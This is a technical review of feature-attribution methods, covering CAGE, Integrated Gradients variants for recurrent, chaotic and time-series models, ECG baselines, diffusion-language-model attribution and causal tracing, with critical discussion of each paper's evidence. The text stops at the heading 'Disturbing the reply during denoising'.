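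If $A$ is the table of weights, with a row and a column for every token, the scores over all routes are

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where $A^k$ covers the routes with $k$ links. The series ends because every link leads back to an earlier token. (The paper also gives a formula for explaining one token, which, taken literally, leaves out routes through more than one generated token.) To explain several tokens, Walker and Ewetz add up their rows. The prompt's scores for any one generated token add up to 1, because each generated token passes on all the credit it receives until the credit reaches the prompt.

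In the copying example, each link on the only route has a weight of 1, so the prompt gets a score of 1 for the second token. CAGE therefore finds the influence that is missed when the prefix is held fixed. However, the score is a share of the credit and does not measure the change in probability, which is 0.8.

### What the weights assume

Setting negative scores to zero discards the information that a word lowered a token's score. In the table, the first prompt word directly lowers the score of the second generated token by 2, yet it ends up with most of the credit. Walker and Ewetz accept this loss because negative weights flip the signs from link to link and can cancel real influence.

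Dividing the scores by their sum removes the size of the effect, so raw scores of 0.03 and 0.01 give the same weights as 3 and 1. A generated token that hardly depends on the prompt still passes all of its credit back, so a prompt word can get a high score for an effect that is close to zero. Walker and Ewetz normalise for a practical reason, since unnormalised values can explode when multiplied along long routes.

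Multiplying the links assumes that anything that influenced a token also influenced whatever that token affected. Suppose a prompt word makes the model write "Paris" rather than "Lyon", and the next word depends only on the previous word being a city name. Both links can be strong, so CAGE can credit the prompt word with influencing the next word, even though changing the prompt word would not have changed the next word. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not as a description of the model's internal computation.

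### Tests of CAGE

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with row attribution on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models, using five ways of scoring the links. One was Integrated Gradients with 20 steps and the embedding of the end-of-text token as the baseline. The models repeated three of nine given facts, solved arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences, and answered MoreHopQA questions, which require combining information from a long text. All scores were for whole sentences.

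The main test replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentences, and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. The table gives the area under this probability curve for the two 8-billion-parameter models, where lower is better. "Sentence removal" scores each link by the drop in log-probability when a sentence is removed.

| Task and model | Integrated Gradients, row | Integrated Gradients, CAGE | Sentence removal, row | Sentence removal, CAGE |
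|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoreHopQA, Llama | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.341 | 0.307 |
| MoreHopQA, Qwen | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.305 | 0.230 |
| Facts, Llama | 0.299 | 0.290 | 0.245 | 0.227 |
| Facts, Qwen | 0.210 | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.159 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.429 | 0.412 | 0.285 | 0.221 |
| Arithmetic, Qwen | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

CAGE had the better average in all 120 comparisons, which covered all models, tasks and scoring methods and included a second version of the measure. The average improvement was 16% on arithmetic and 11% on the other tasks. The gains were usually smaller with Integrated Gradients than with sentence removal. Even with CAGE, Integrated Gradients did worse than plain sentence removal in five of the six rows.

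This consistency is good evidence that the links between generated tokens carry useful information. It is less clear that the test measures passed-on influence, because the test only recalculates the probability of the original reply. In the copying example, changing the prompt lowers the probability of the whole reply from 0.9 to 0.1, but leaves the probability of the second token given the first at 1. The test therefore detects passed-on influence only if the measured probability includes the intermediate text. It is unclear whether it does, because the paper calls the measured quantity both the output probability and the generation probability. Letting the model write new replies to the altered prompts would be a more direct test.

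Another test used the padded arithmetic problems, where only the original sentences should matter. Coverage was the fraction of those sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. With sentence removal on Qwen 3 8B, coverage rose from 0.230 to 0.425. With Integrated Gradients, it fell slightly on the 8-billion-parameter models, from 0.160 to 0.151 for Llama and from 0.582 to 0.580 for Qwen. Coverage is a fair measure only if every original sentence deserves about the same credit. Combining many rows of scores tends to even them out, which could raise coverage even if the routes are wrong.

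Walker and Ewetz also removed their assumptions one at a time, on 100 MoreHopQA questions with Qwen 3 8B. With sentence removal, the area rose from 0.186 for full CAGE to 0.212 without dividing by the sum, and to 0.214 when negative scores were allowed as well. They conclude that relaxing either condition always makes the results worse. But when they scored links by attention multiplied by Integrated Gradients, removing the division lowered the area from 0.351 to 0.346. They did not report areas for plain Integrated Gradients in this experiment.

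*Tracing the Evidence* uses nearly the same series for models that process images, but multiplies each route by $\gamma^k$, where $k$ is the number of links in the route and $\gamma$ is a constant the user chooses. It divides all the links by the largest one rather than making each token's links add up to 1. In one photograph, the relevant evidence was a police officer's cap, which ranked 164th among 176 image patches by direct influence. It ranked 51st when the method followed only the strongest route through the model's reasoning and 2nd when it added up all the routes, so many weak routes can together matter more than one strong one. The full method also did better in the paper's wider tests, but it rescales image scores relative to text scores as well, so those results don't isolate the benefit of counting every route.

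### Trajectories that we can differentiate

Hidden states pass from step to step along with tokens, so even when the reply is fixed, the hidden states at its positions still change with the prompt. Some layers of Qwen3.5-9B also keep a recurrent memory, which each token updates and later tokens read. DeltaTrace, by Liang and colleagues, traces the credit for each read back through the memory updates to the tokens that made them. On this model, DeltaTrace had a lower area than FlashTrace in the token-replacement test on 9 of 13 tasks.

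These updates involve no sampling, so gradients can cross them. The same is true of any system whose state follows a smooth rule $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the input at time $t$. If we write out the steps one after another, we get an ordinary deep network, which researchers call the unrolled model. Each state is a hidden layer of this network, and each input enters at a different depth. By the chain rule, the final state responds to an earlier one at a rate

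$$\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial s_t} = \frac{\partial s_T}{\partial s_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial s_{t+2}}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial s_t}.$$

(If the state consists of several numbers, each factor is a matrix.)

Suppose each state is half the previous state plus the current input. The initial state is 0 and the inputs are 4, 0 and 1, so the states are 4, 2 and 2. With a baseline of zero for every input, the attributions are as follows.

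| Target score | First input | Second input | Third input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of the three states | 7 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The first input contributes 4 to the first state, 2 to the second and 1 to the last. It therefore gets the same credit as the third input for the final state, but gets 7 for the sum of the states. We should therefore expect the total rainfall in a simulated week to have different attributions from the rainfall on its last day.

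We can also score the states. The second state forms a full layer only together with the third input, which enters later. Each gets a credit of 1 for the final state. The first state also gets 1, because its whole contribution passes through the second. Adding the credits of both states would count the first input's effect twice, just as adding the totals of several layers does. If we instead hold the second state at 2, as we would hold a generated prefix fixed, only the third input gets credit.

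If the target is the sum of the states, earlier states affect it both directly and through later states. A full layer after the second step then has to include the first state, the second state and the third input. Their credits are 4, 3 and 1.

Every path gives the same scores here because the system is linear. In a nonlinear system, layer Integrated Gradients and conductance can assign different scores, as they do in other networks.

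### Chaotic systems

The halving in the example makes old inputs fade. If each state were twice the previous state plus the input, the first input would contribute 16 to the final state instead of 1. Small differences also grow in a chaotic system, but its states stay within bounds. Over a long forecast, the gradients can therefore be very large while the total change stays limited. The gradients along the path then have to cancel, and adding them up accurately takes many integration steps.

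*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* tested attribution methods on the Lorenz-63 system:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac83 z .$$

The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, which takes 25 steps of an ordinary simulation. The network accounted for 99.99% of the variance on test data. Because the equations are known, the researchers could also calculate the true system's derivatives. They substituted these for the network's gradients in the formulas for Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, and gradient times input. This gave them a physical reference for each score.

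At 500 points, each kind of score agreed best with its own reference. The sizes of the scores correlated with those of the matching reference at 0.86 to 0.99, except for one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. With references of another kind, the correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient therefore estimate different quantities rather than a single true importance.

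The network's slopes matched the true ones least well on the two lobes of the Lorenz system, where its forecasts were most accurate. Small errors hardly grow there, so a network can predict well even if its slopes are wrong. In the unstable region between the lobes, forecast errors were larger, but the network's slopes were closer to the true ones. An attribution can therefore describe the network correctly and still be wrong about the system that the network imitates, even when the network's forecasts are accurate.

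The experiment explained one forecast of 0.25 time units. Longer forecasts usually feed each prediction back in as the next input. The paper warns that errors then build up in the explanations as well as the predictions, but it doesn't measure this buildup.

Weather forecasters have long used adjoint models to calculate gradients through whole simulations. Backpropagation does the same calculation in a neural network. The paper's survey of such work includes a 2026 study by Vonich and Hakim, who used gradients through the weather model GraphCast to correct its starting conditions and reduced ten-day forecast errors by 86%. But Tian and colleagues, also in 2026, found that GraphCast's gradients, though numerically exact, showed it to be about ten times too sensitive to moisture. Gradients through a long simulation can therefore help improve a forecast even if they don't reliably show how the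 atmosphere behaves.

### Baselines that the system never visits

For Lorenz-63, a state of zero solves the equations, but it is unstable and lies away from the region where the system moves. Attributions from this baseline therefore explain the difference from a state the system never visits. The same can happen with a mean baseline. The paper suggests using a typical state for the time of year, a reference forecast or another run of the same forecast instead.

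Each of these baselines suits a different question. The paper describes work by Mamalakis and colleagues (2023), who trained a network to estimate the global mean temperature from a map of temperatures. With a baseline of 0°C everywhere, the attributions for 2022 were spread over the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850 to 1880, they highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans, the places that made 2022 warmer than that period. With the map for 2025, the attributions were small because the predictions for 2022 and 2025 differed by only 0.3°C.

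Even a realistic baseline and path don't fully remove the problem, because a partial derivative measures how the output changes when one variable changes and the others stay fixed. Suppose two variables are always equal in the data, and a model computes $x_2 + 0.2(x_1 - x_2)$. On real data this equals $x_2$, but Integrated Gradients still gives $x_1$ a score of 0.2 along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, where the variables stay equal.

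*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) treats a similar result as an error. It compares a model that ignores a variable with another that gives identical outputs on all realistic data. Integrated Gradients and a version of it for time series both gave the variable a score of 0 in the first model and 0.20 in the second. The score of 0.20 correctly reflects how the second model would react to impossible data, but it is misleading about what determines the model's predictions in practice. In the example with two equal variables, though, we can't tell from real data which variable the model uses, so a rule based only on real data would not determine how to divide the credit either.

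### Keeping parts of a time series in place

Attributions for time series usually start from a baseline of zero. The path from zero to the series 2, 4, 6 passes through 1, 2, 3, so the values keep the same proportions. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) object in *TIMING* that such a path can't show what happens when the relation between earlier and later values breaks down. The scaled-down series may also be unlike anything in the training data.

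Their method keeps random segments of the series at their actual values while the rest moves from zero. Let $M$ be a table with a 1 for every value that moves and a 0 for every value that stays. The score for variable $d$ at time $t$ is

$$x_{t,d}\;\mathbb{E}_M\!\left[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,d}}\big(\alpha M \odot x + (1-M)\odot x\big)\,d\alpha \;\Big|\; M_{t,d} = 1\right],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The average covers only the tables in which the value being scored moves. To save time, the method draws new segments at every point on the path rather than calculating a full integral for each table, so it needs about as many gradients as ordinary Integrated Gradients. By default, it draws 50 segments of 10 to 48 time steps at each point.

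The scores no longer add up to the change in output. Suppose the output is $x_1x_2$ and both values are 1, with baselines of 0. Then $x_1$ gets 1/2 if $x_2$ moves with it and 1 if $x_2$ stays at 1. If both cases are equally likely, each value gets 3/4 on average, for a total of 1.5 instead of 1. The method is a compromise between moving all values at once and moving one at a time, which is how Sequential Integrated Gradients handles words.

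Jang and colleagues also changed how they tested the scores. A common test removes all the highest-scoring values together. If one of them raised a probability by 0.3 and another lowered it by 0.3, removing both leaves the probability unchanged, and both wrongly appear unimportant. Jang and colleagues instead remove values one at a time and add up the absolute changes, which gives 0.6 here. The table gives this sum, across all class probabilities, after removing 10% of the values (higher is better).

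| Data | Zeros, Integrated Gradients | Zeros, TIMING | Averages, Integrated Gradients | Averages, TIMING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care deaths | 0.549 | 0.597 | 0.243 | 0.250 |
| Physical activity | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Boiler faults | 0.752 | 1.578 | 0.759 | 1.259 |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.052 | 0.057 |
| Faulty silicon wafers | 0.500 | 0.674 | 0.500 | 0.674 |
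| Freezer power use | 0.405 | 0.409 | 0.405 | 0.409 |

"Zeros" and "averages" refer to the values that replaced the removed ones. TIMING beat ordinary Integrated Gradients in every comparison, but by a wide margin only for boilers and wafers. For intensive-care deaths, its lead was 0.048 with zeros and 0.007 with averages, so part of its advantage there may come from testing with the same replacement that the method's path uses. In a separate comparison on these patients, keeping segments in place helped a little more than keeping random single values. After 50 values were removed, the scores were 0.366 for segments, up to 0.354 for random single values, and 0.342 for ordinary Integrated Gradients.

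The choice of test matters more than the choice between these methods. When Jang and colleagues removed 20% of the intensive-care values together, the model kept its original prediction for about 97% of patients with either method, compared with 92% for ContraLSP, a method that learns which values to mask. ContraLSP was better on this older test, but it scored only 0.013 on the new one after 50 removals. The older test misses effects that cancel, while the new one gives high scores for values that push the prediction back and forth, even if they have little effect together.

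Synthetic data allows a different check, because the researchers choose which values determine the answer. On one such dataset, TIMING scored 0.926 for precision and 0.434 for recall, so most of the values it highlighted were right, but it missed many others. Ordinary Integrated Gradients scored almost the same, at 0.918 and 0.433, while ContraLSP reached 0.970 and 0.851. Jang and colleagues reply that a model may not have learned to use the values that generated the data. That is a fair reason not to assume the model relies on those values, but the result does not support the claim that the new path finds more of them.

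Replacing values with zeros can also distort the output of a model trained without gaps in its inputs. In *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026) address this by training two copies of each recommendation model, one normally and one with 5% of each user's history masked. They compute attribution scores for the first copy, then test them on the second by masking 5% of the history at a time. For two widely used models, SASRec and BERT4Rec, the correlation between the Integrated Gradients scores and the predicted probability after masking was below −0.9 in every setting (−1 is best). This evidence for Integrated Gradients on sequences does not rely on unfamiliar inputs, although the two copies may use different parts of a user's history.

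### Aligning a heartbeat with its baseline

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and a living heart never produces an all-zero recording. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) uses a resting recording of the same kind of signal as the baseline, because cardiologists judge an ECG by comparing it with a normal one. But Integrated Gradients subtracts the baseline from the input sample by sample, and two recordings rarely start at the same point in a heartbeat.

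Suppose a heartbeat has four samples, 0, 3, 0 and 1, and the baseline is the same heartbeat shifted one sample later, 1, 0, 3 and 0. A model that adds up the squares of the samples gives 10 for both, but Integrated Gradients assigns −1, 9, −9 and 1 to the four samples. These scores add up to zero, so they pass a completeness check, but they reflect only the shift. If we line up the two heartbeats first, every score is zero.

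Getnet and colleagues therefore try every shift of the resting signal within one heartbeat and choose the one with the largest absolute inner product with the signal being explained. They applied this to a network that recognises seven activities, from sitting to running, with 98.5% accuracy, using data from 54 people. To make the scores easier to read, they divided the time between successive heartbeats into four equal parts and summed the scores in each. The parts around the T wave, when the heart's main chambers recover, and the P wave, when its upper chambers activate, almost always scored highest. The QRS complex, the tall spike between them, scored low.

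Getnet and colleagues attribute this to exercise changing the P and T waves more than the QRS complex. The alignment may also contribute. The tallest part of the signal has the most effect on an inner product, so the chosen shift tends to line up the spikes. The signal then differs little from the baseline there, which limits the score even if the network relies on the spike. A single shift also can't align a whole recording when the heart beats faster than it did at rest. The paper doesn't compare its baseline numerically with a zero or unaligned one, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

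In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) score whole medical intervals of a signal, such as the P wave or the QRS complex, instead of single samples, and score the patient's age and sex on the same scale. Doctors can interpret these intervals more easily, but scoring one still requires deciding what the signal would look like without it. They find that this replacement often dominates the explanation.

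## Attribution across layers and denoising steps in diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model runs all its layers again at every denoising step, so its attributions can vary with both the layer and the step. Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients, which Aswal and Hudelot introduced in October 2026, scores the tokens of a prompt with a separate layer Integrated Gradients calculation for each combination of layer and step. Completeness and the other axioms hold within each calculation, but most of Aswal and Hudelot's conclusions come from comparing scores across calculations, and no axiom covers those comparisons.

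### One cell of the grid

Let $C$ be the prompt and $X_t$ the reply at denoising step $t$, with tokens in some positions and masks in the rest. The calculation for layer $\ell$ has five steps.

1. Choose the target tokens $y_i$. By default, these are the tokens the model has already written into $X_t$, which Aswal and Hudelot call a self-generated target.
2. Run the model on the prompt and the partial reply, and record the layer's activations $a$.
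3. Replace every prompt token with a mask, keep the partial reply as it is, run the model again and record the activations $a'$.
4. Apply Integrated Gradients along the straight line from $a'$ to $a$.
5. Add up the scores of the hidden dimensions at each position, and report the sums for the prompt positions.

The target score is the summed log-probability of the target tokens,

$$F_t(X_t, C) = \sum_i m_i \log p_t(y_i \mid X_t, C),$$

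where $m_i$ is 0 for positions that don't count yet and 1 for the others.

The user can also supply a target that stays the same at every step, such as the correct answer. In two of their three experiments, Aswal and Hudelot replaced the sum with a bounded, mean-centred score that adjusts for length, because the number of filled positions grows during generation.

The scores at all positions add up to the change in the target score when the actual prompt replaces the masked one. We could measure this total with two runs of the model, so Integrated Gradients is needed only to divide it among positions. Aswal and Hudelot don't mask individual prompt tokens to test this division, and they describe the scores as hypotheses that interventions should confirm.

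The method is presented as the first to put the framework of *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* into practice for diffusion models. But it doesn't exactly match any of the framework's three diffusion settings, because it scores only prompt tokens and explains the reply at one step rather than the final text. It also never perturbs a step and then runs denoising to the end, so high scores at one step don't show that the output was decided there.

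### Comparing layers

At a given step, the total is the same at every layer, but only if we include the positions of the reply. The prompt's share of the total has to shrink with depth. At the embeddings, the partial reply is identical in both runs, so the prompt positions hold the entire total. After the last layer, the model computes each logit from the activations at a single position, so nearly all the credit belongs to the positions where it reads out the reply. (DiffuGPT-M, the model in the experiments, predicts each token from the position before it, so the last prompt position can keep some credit.)

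Aswal and Hudelot illustrate the method with a hand-picked question about whether "channel" has the same meaning in two sentences. Both occurrences of the word and the content words around them have high scores, which decrease from the shallow layers to the deep ones. We would expect some decrease in any example because information moves out of the prompt positions, so the decrease doesn't show that the deeper layers matter less to the answer.

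### Comparing steps

Comparisons between steps are harder to interpret because the total changes. Suppose a model writes "New" and then "York". The probabilities for "York" in the table are invented. The total is the change in the log-probability of "York" when we add the prompt.

| State of the reply | Probability with the prompt | Probability with the prompt masked | Total attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
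| Both positions masked | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.77 |
| "New" filled in | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Both filled in | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

The total falls because the words already in the reply make "York" likely even without the prompt. The prompt may also have led the model to write "New", but holding the partial reply fixed leaves out this earlier influence. The grid would include all three totals if "York" were a fixed target, but only the zero if the target were self-generated, because "York" would then count only once it is in the reply.

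A finding about one state of a diffusion model's reply may not hold for the next, because even one extra correct token can change the model's behaviour considerably. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) edited facts stored in the weights of LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. When they chose each edit with the whole answer masked, it worked for 92% of one-token answers but only 27% of four-token answers. Even when the edited model correctly predicted a fully masked four-token answer, revealing one correct token led it to get at least one of the others wrong in 53% of cases. Including partly filled answers when choosing the edits raised the success rate for four-token answers to 73%.

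The hidden states of diffusion language models also encode the fraction of the reply that is complete. *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari et al., 2026) trained small networks to predict this fraction from a single hidden state in LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, another diffusion model. In LLaDA-1.5, the predictions explained more than half of the variance at every layer, and the results for Dream were similar. Shifting late-layer activations towards those typical of a more complete reply made the models more confident, and shifting them the other way made the models less confident. Random shifts of the same size had no consistent effect. Differences between steps in the grid may therefore partly reflect a general change in confidence. Masking the prompt could also affect this signal by adding masks, although the paper measured completeness only over the reply.

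### Scoring tokens the model can already see

Every token in a self-generated target is already in the model's input when the method scores it. The paper does not examine what this implies, so the interpretation here is an inference from the definition.

The training loss of a masked diffusion model covers only masked positions, as Park and Jo explain. The model therefore has no training target for its prediction at a position that already contains a token, and it may copy that token. In one of Aswal and Hudelot's checks, the model's most likely token matched the existing one at 78.9% of filled positions.

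If the model copies a token with near certainty whether or not the prompt is present, the prompt gets almost no credit, even if it was the reason the model chose that token. If the model doesn't copy the token, the score measures the prompt's effect on a prediction that generation no longer uses. Either way, the score doesn't explain the original choice. Scoring each token in the last state where its position was still masked would be a more direct way to study that choice.

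A model's predictions for many tokens may also stop changing long before it writes them. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (Lu, 2026) recorded LLaDA-8B-Base's predictions for masked words in encyclopedia text over 32 steps. On average, the predictions stopped changing after 3.4 steps for numbers, 4.1 for nouns and 4.9 for function words. If DiffuGPT-M behaves similarly, self-generated targets leave out many of the steps at which the prompt influences word choice.

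The timing of the scores also depends on the sampling rule. In these experiments, the sampler filled masked positions at random, each with probability $1/(t+1)$. If $t$ counts the steps that remain, each token is equally likely to appear at any of the 64 steps. A four-token answer would then still be fully masked after the first step with probability $(63/64)^4$, or about 94%. In the word-sense experiment, 93% of examples had no attribution at step 1. Chance could therefore explain most of these missing scores, whether or not the model already favoured an answer.

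### Word senses

Aswal and Hudelot tested the method on DiffuGPT-M, which has 355 million parameters and 24 layers, after fine-tuning it to classify whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy on 500 test questions was 63.6%. It was strongly biased towards "Yes", with 90.8% accuracy when the meanings matched and 36.4% when they differed.

One possible explanation was that the model draws on different layers for the two answers. To test this, they summed the absolute scores of the prompt tokens at each layer, used the sums as weights to average the layer numbers, and then averaged the result over the denoising steps. They also recorded when the probability of the eventual answer rose above 0.5 and stayed there.

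| Measure | "Yes" responses | "No" responses | Area under the curve | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attribution depth | 7.017 | 7.014 | 0.503 | 0.916 |
| Time of commitment | 0.073 | 0.271 | 0.342 | below 0.0001 |

The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen "Yes" response has a higher value than a randomly chosen "No" response, so 0.5 means no difference. The commitment times appear to be fractions of the whole process, which would put them at about step 5 for "Yes" and step 17 for "No".

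Aswal and Hudelot conclude that attribution depth does not explain the bias. The two average depths are close, but they come from a different part of the process than the commitment times. The depth calculation leaves out steps with no attribution, which make up 22.3% of the total. This excludes 93% of examples at step 1, 51% at step 11 and 10% at step 31. The commitment measure tracks the probability of the answer even while its position is masked, so many "Yes" responses were already settled at steps that the depth calculation left out. The result is good evidence that the model supports the two answers from similar depths once part of the reply is visible, but it doesn't test whether the initial decisions draw on different layers. A fixed target of "Yes" minus "No" could test that, because it would give attributions from the first step.

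The depth measure also covers only prompt positions, where attribution has to fade towards the top of the network. The average of 7 may therefore reflect how quickly information leaves those positions. This would affect both answers, so it is less of a problem for comparing them than for identifying which layers do the computation.

### Reasoning over a chain of facts

In the second experiment, each prompt contains invented facts such as "Every yerpus is a zumpus" and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. A chain of two to five facts leads to the correct option, and the other facts are distractors. Of 500 replies, 286 counted as successes and 69 gave the wrong option. Aswal and Hudelot left out the other 145, which named the wrong person or a category that wasn't one of the two options.

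The target was the log-probability of the correct answer sentence minus that of the same sentence with the wrong option. Both sentences stayed fixed, so the target did not change between steps, although the partial reply did. Aswal and Hudelot calculated the correct chain's share of the positive attribution to fact tokens and subtracted its share of all fact tokens. For example, a chain with 30% of the fact tokens and 45% of the positive attribution would have a gap of 0.15.

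The gap averaged 0.150 for successes. Random sets of facts of the same size averaged −0.020, and 95% of them were below 0.075. This is good evidence that the attributions favour the relevant facts when the model answers correctly. The gap was 0.138 for failures, and the area under the curve for the difference between the groups was 0.524, with a p-value of 0.53. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that failures don't come from attribution shifting to distractors.

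This conclusion is too strong. With 286 successes and 69 failures, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.60 for the area, so the result rules out only a large difference. The analysis also leaves out about two-thirds of the unsuccessful replies. Some of the omitted replies followed a chain of facts to a category that wasn't one of the options, and we might expect distractors to influence those replies most.

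The attributions for failures are also difficult to interpret because a wrong chain can share facts with the correct one. Facts that the model cited in a wrong answer scored 4.77 higher per token than other facts. But where the cited chain and the correct chain diverged, their scores did not clearly differ (gap = −1.46, p = 0.52). The attributions therefore don't show which chain the model followed where it went wrong.

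The share of attribution on the correct chain was larger in later layers and at earlier denoising steps. This share is a ratio, so it can be high in a late layer even if the prompt positions have little attribution left and contribute little to the answer there.

### Filling in a missing sentence

The third experiment used 1,000 five-sentence stories. For each story, the model wrote the third sentence from the other four, and Aswal and Hudelot measured the sentence's quality by how many words it shared with the original. They added up the absolute scores of the surrounding words to get the context mass, and checked whether this was higher for better sentences.

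The correlation between context mass and quality depended on the target. Pooled over all steps, it was 0.013 with the self-generated target and 0.197 with the original sentence as a fixed target. With the fixed target, it stayed between 0.192 and 0.241 at every step. Aswal and Hudelot suspect that the fixed target inflates the correlation. A sentence close to the original is also close to the fixed target, which may make the gradients larger regardless of how much the model uses the context. This is a good reason not to treat the higher correlation as evidence that context improves the sentence.

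With the self-generated target, the correlation was near zero at first and rose later in denoising. Aswal and Hudelot conclude from this that reliance on context predicts quality once the sentence has taken shape, but another of their tests gives little support for this. They divided the stories into better and worse halves and calculated the chance that a story from the better half had more context mass than one from the worse half. This chance ranged from 0.485 to 0.533 over the 32 steps they analysed, was never significantly different from 0.5, and was 0.486 at step 63. A few stories with extreme values can produce a correlation but have much less effect on this test. Any late association is therefore weak or limited to a minority of stories.

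The average context mass itself changed during generation, as did the number of stories in the average.

| Step | Stories with at least one scored token | Average context mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 102.0 |
| 11 | 792 | 83.7 |
| 21 | 949 | 69.7 |
| 39 | 1,000 | 59.4 |
| 45 | 1,000 | 58.9 |
| 63 | 1,000 | 63.9 |

Aswal and Hudelot describe the rise between steps 39 and 63 as a late increase in reliance on context. The rise is small compared with the earlier fall, and both changes are hard to interpret because the averages cover different stories or tokens at different steps. At step 1, the average includes only stories in which the sampler happened to fill a position, which favours longer sentences. From step 39, the set of stories is constant, but the scored tokens still change. Under the random schedule, about 61% of the positions would be full at step 39 and 98% at step 63. With the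 fixed target, attributions shrank during denoising. For example, the average magnitude in the left context fell from 2.4 at step 1 to 1.0 at step 63. The late rise may therefore be specific to the self-generated target.

The preference for context on the left also depends on the target. With the self-generated target, the left side had more mass in 57.8% of the combinations of story and step, and the average ratio of right to left was 0.984. With the fixed target, the average ratio was 1.121, which favours the right. The p-value for the left preference is below $10^{-200}$, but the test greatly overstates the evidence because it treats 28,514 combinations from 1,000 stories as independent. The finding that the model uses both sides is more secure because it holds with both targets.

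### How accurate the integration was

Aswal and Hudelot checked completeness for one reply, at 12 layers and 6 of the 12 denoising steps. With 1,000 integration points, the largest error was 0.8% of the change in the target score. The error shrank for every combination of layer and step as they increased the number of points from 200 to 1,000, so the code appears to calculate the integral correctly.

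The experiments used only 12 integration points, and the replies took 64 denoising steps. The paper says that the residual is within tolerance at 12 points, but the check it cites started at 200. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of points, the worst cell would have an error of about 66% at 12 points. This extrapolation is rough, and other cells had smaller errors. The only check at 12 points compared a faster way of running the calculation with the full one. Both use the same integration points, so their agreement doesn't measure the integration error.

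A ranking of tokens can still be useful when the residual is large, as Nguyen's experiments with expert routing showed. A large residual is a greater problem when comparing the size of attributions at different steps. Relative errors were largest at early steps, where masking the prompt changed the score least, so they could distort those cells more than later ones. The completeness check also used the bounded score, whereas the experiment with chains of facts used the plain sum. Repeating the check with 12 points on a sample of the actual replies would show how much this matters.

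### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that researchers have also applied to diffusion models. They damage the input so that the model loses the correct answer $o$, then restore some of the activations from the undamaged run. The usual measure is the share of the lost probability that returns:

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}}(o) - p_{\text{damaged}}(o)}{p_{\text{clean}}(o) - p_{\text{damaged}}(o)} .$$

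A value of 1 means that restoring these activations brings back the answer completely.

Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) extended this to the whole denoising process in *TimeROME-DLM*. They added random noise to the embeddings of a fact's subject at every step, then restored the subject's activations at one layer and one step. They let the model continue filling in the reply by itself and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer at later steps. The measured effect therefore includes influence that passes through newly written tokens. Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients excludes this influence because it holds the partial reply fixed.

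Two other studies traced facts within a single run of the model, with the answer masked. Park and Jo added noise to the subject, while Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, replaced the subject with masks, a form of corruption used in the model's training.

| Study | Model | Where restoring the subject's activations helped most | When |
|---|---|---|---|
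| Yao and colleagues | LLaDA-8B-Base | Residual stream, layers 8 to 19 of 32 | Steps 1 and 2 of 8, counting from 0 |
| Guo and colleagues | LLaDA-8B | Layers 0 to 8 | Single run |
| Park and Jo | LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-7B | Early-to-middle feed-forward networks, at the subject's last token | Single run |

Yao and colleagues found only small effects from feed-forward networks, while the other two studies found large ones. This may be because Yao and colleagues restored one layer at a time, so they could have missed the joint effect of several layers. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, no single feed-forward network had an effect above about 0.03, but restoring those in layers 1 to 8 together had an effect of 0.781. Also restoring the attention step of layer 0 raised the effect to 0.943.

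Restoring several layers together can also mislead. When Guo and colleagues restored ten adjacent layers at a time, they saw a second peak at layers 18 to 25. No single layer in that range had a large effect, so they attribute the peak to many small, redundant contributions rather than a second place where the model retrieves the fact.

They also found that information moves between positions as early as the first layer. When they allowed the subject's tokens to attend only to the words that express the relation, such as "plays for", the first attention step kept 84% of its effect. A prompt position's score in Aswal and Hudelot's grid may therefore partly reflect other words in the prompt, even in shallow layers.

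The timing Yao and colleagues report is tentative because it comes from eight facts. It may also partly result from the procedure, since a restoration may be too late to help once the model has written a wrong answer. They used the result to make LLaDA forget a set of facts by changing its activations at layer 19. Applying the change at every step lowered the log-probability of those facts by 83, compared with 32 for an early step alone, so the effect was not confined to the early steps. The strongest version also lowered the log-probability by 54 for text the model was supposed to retain, so its success is weak evidence that layer 19 holds those particular facts.

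### Disturbing the reply during denoising

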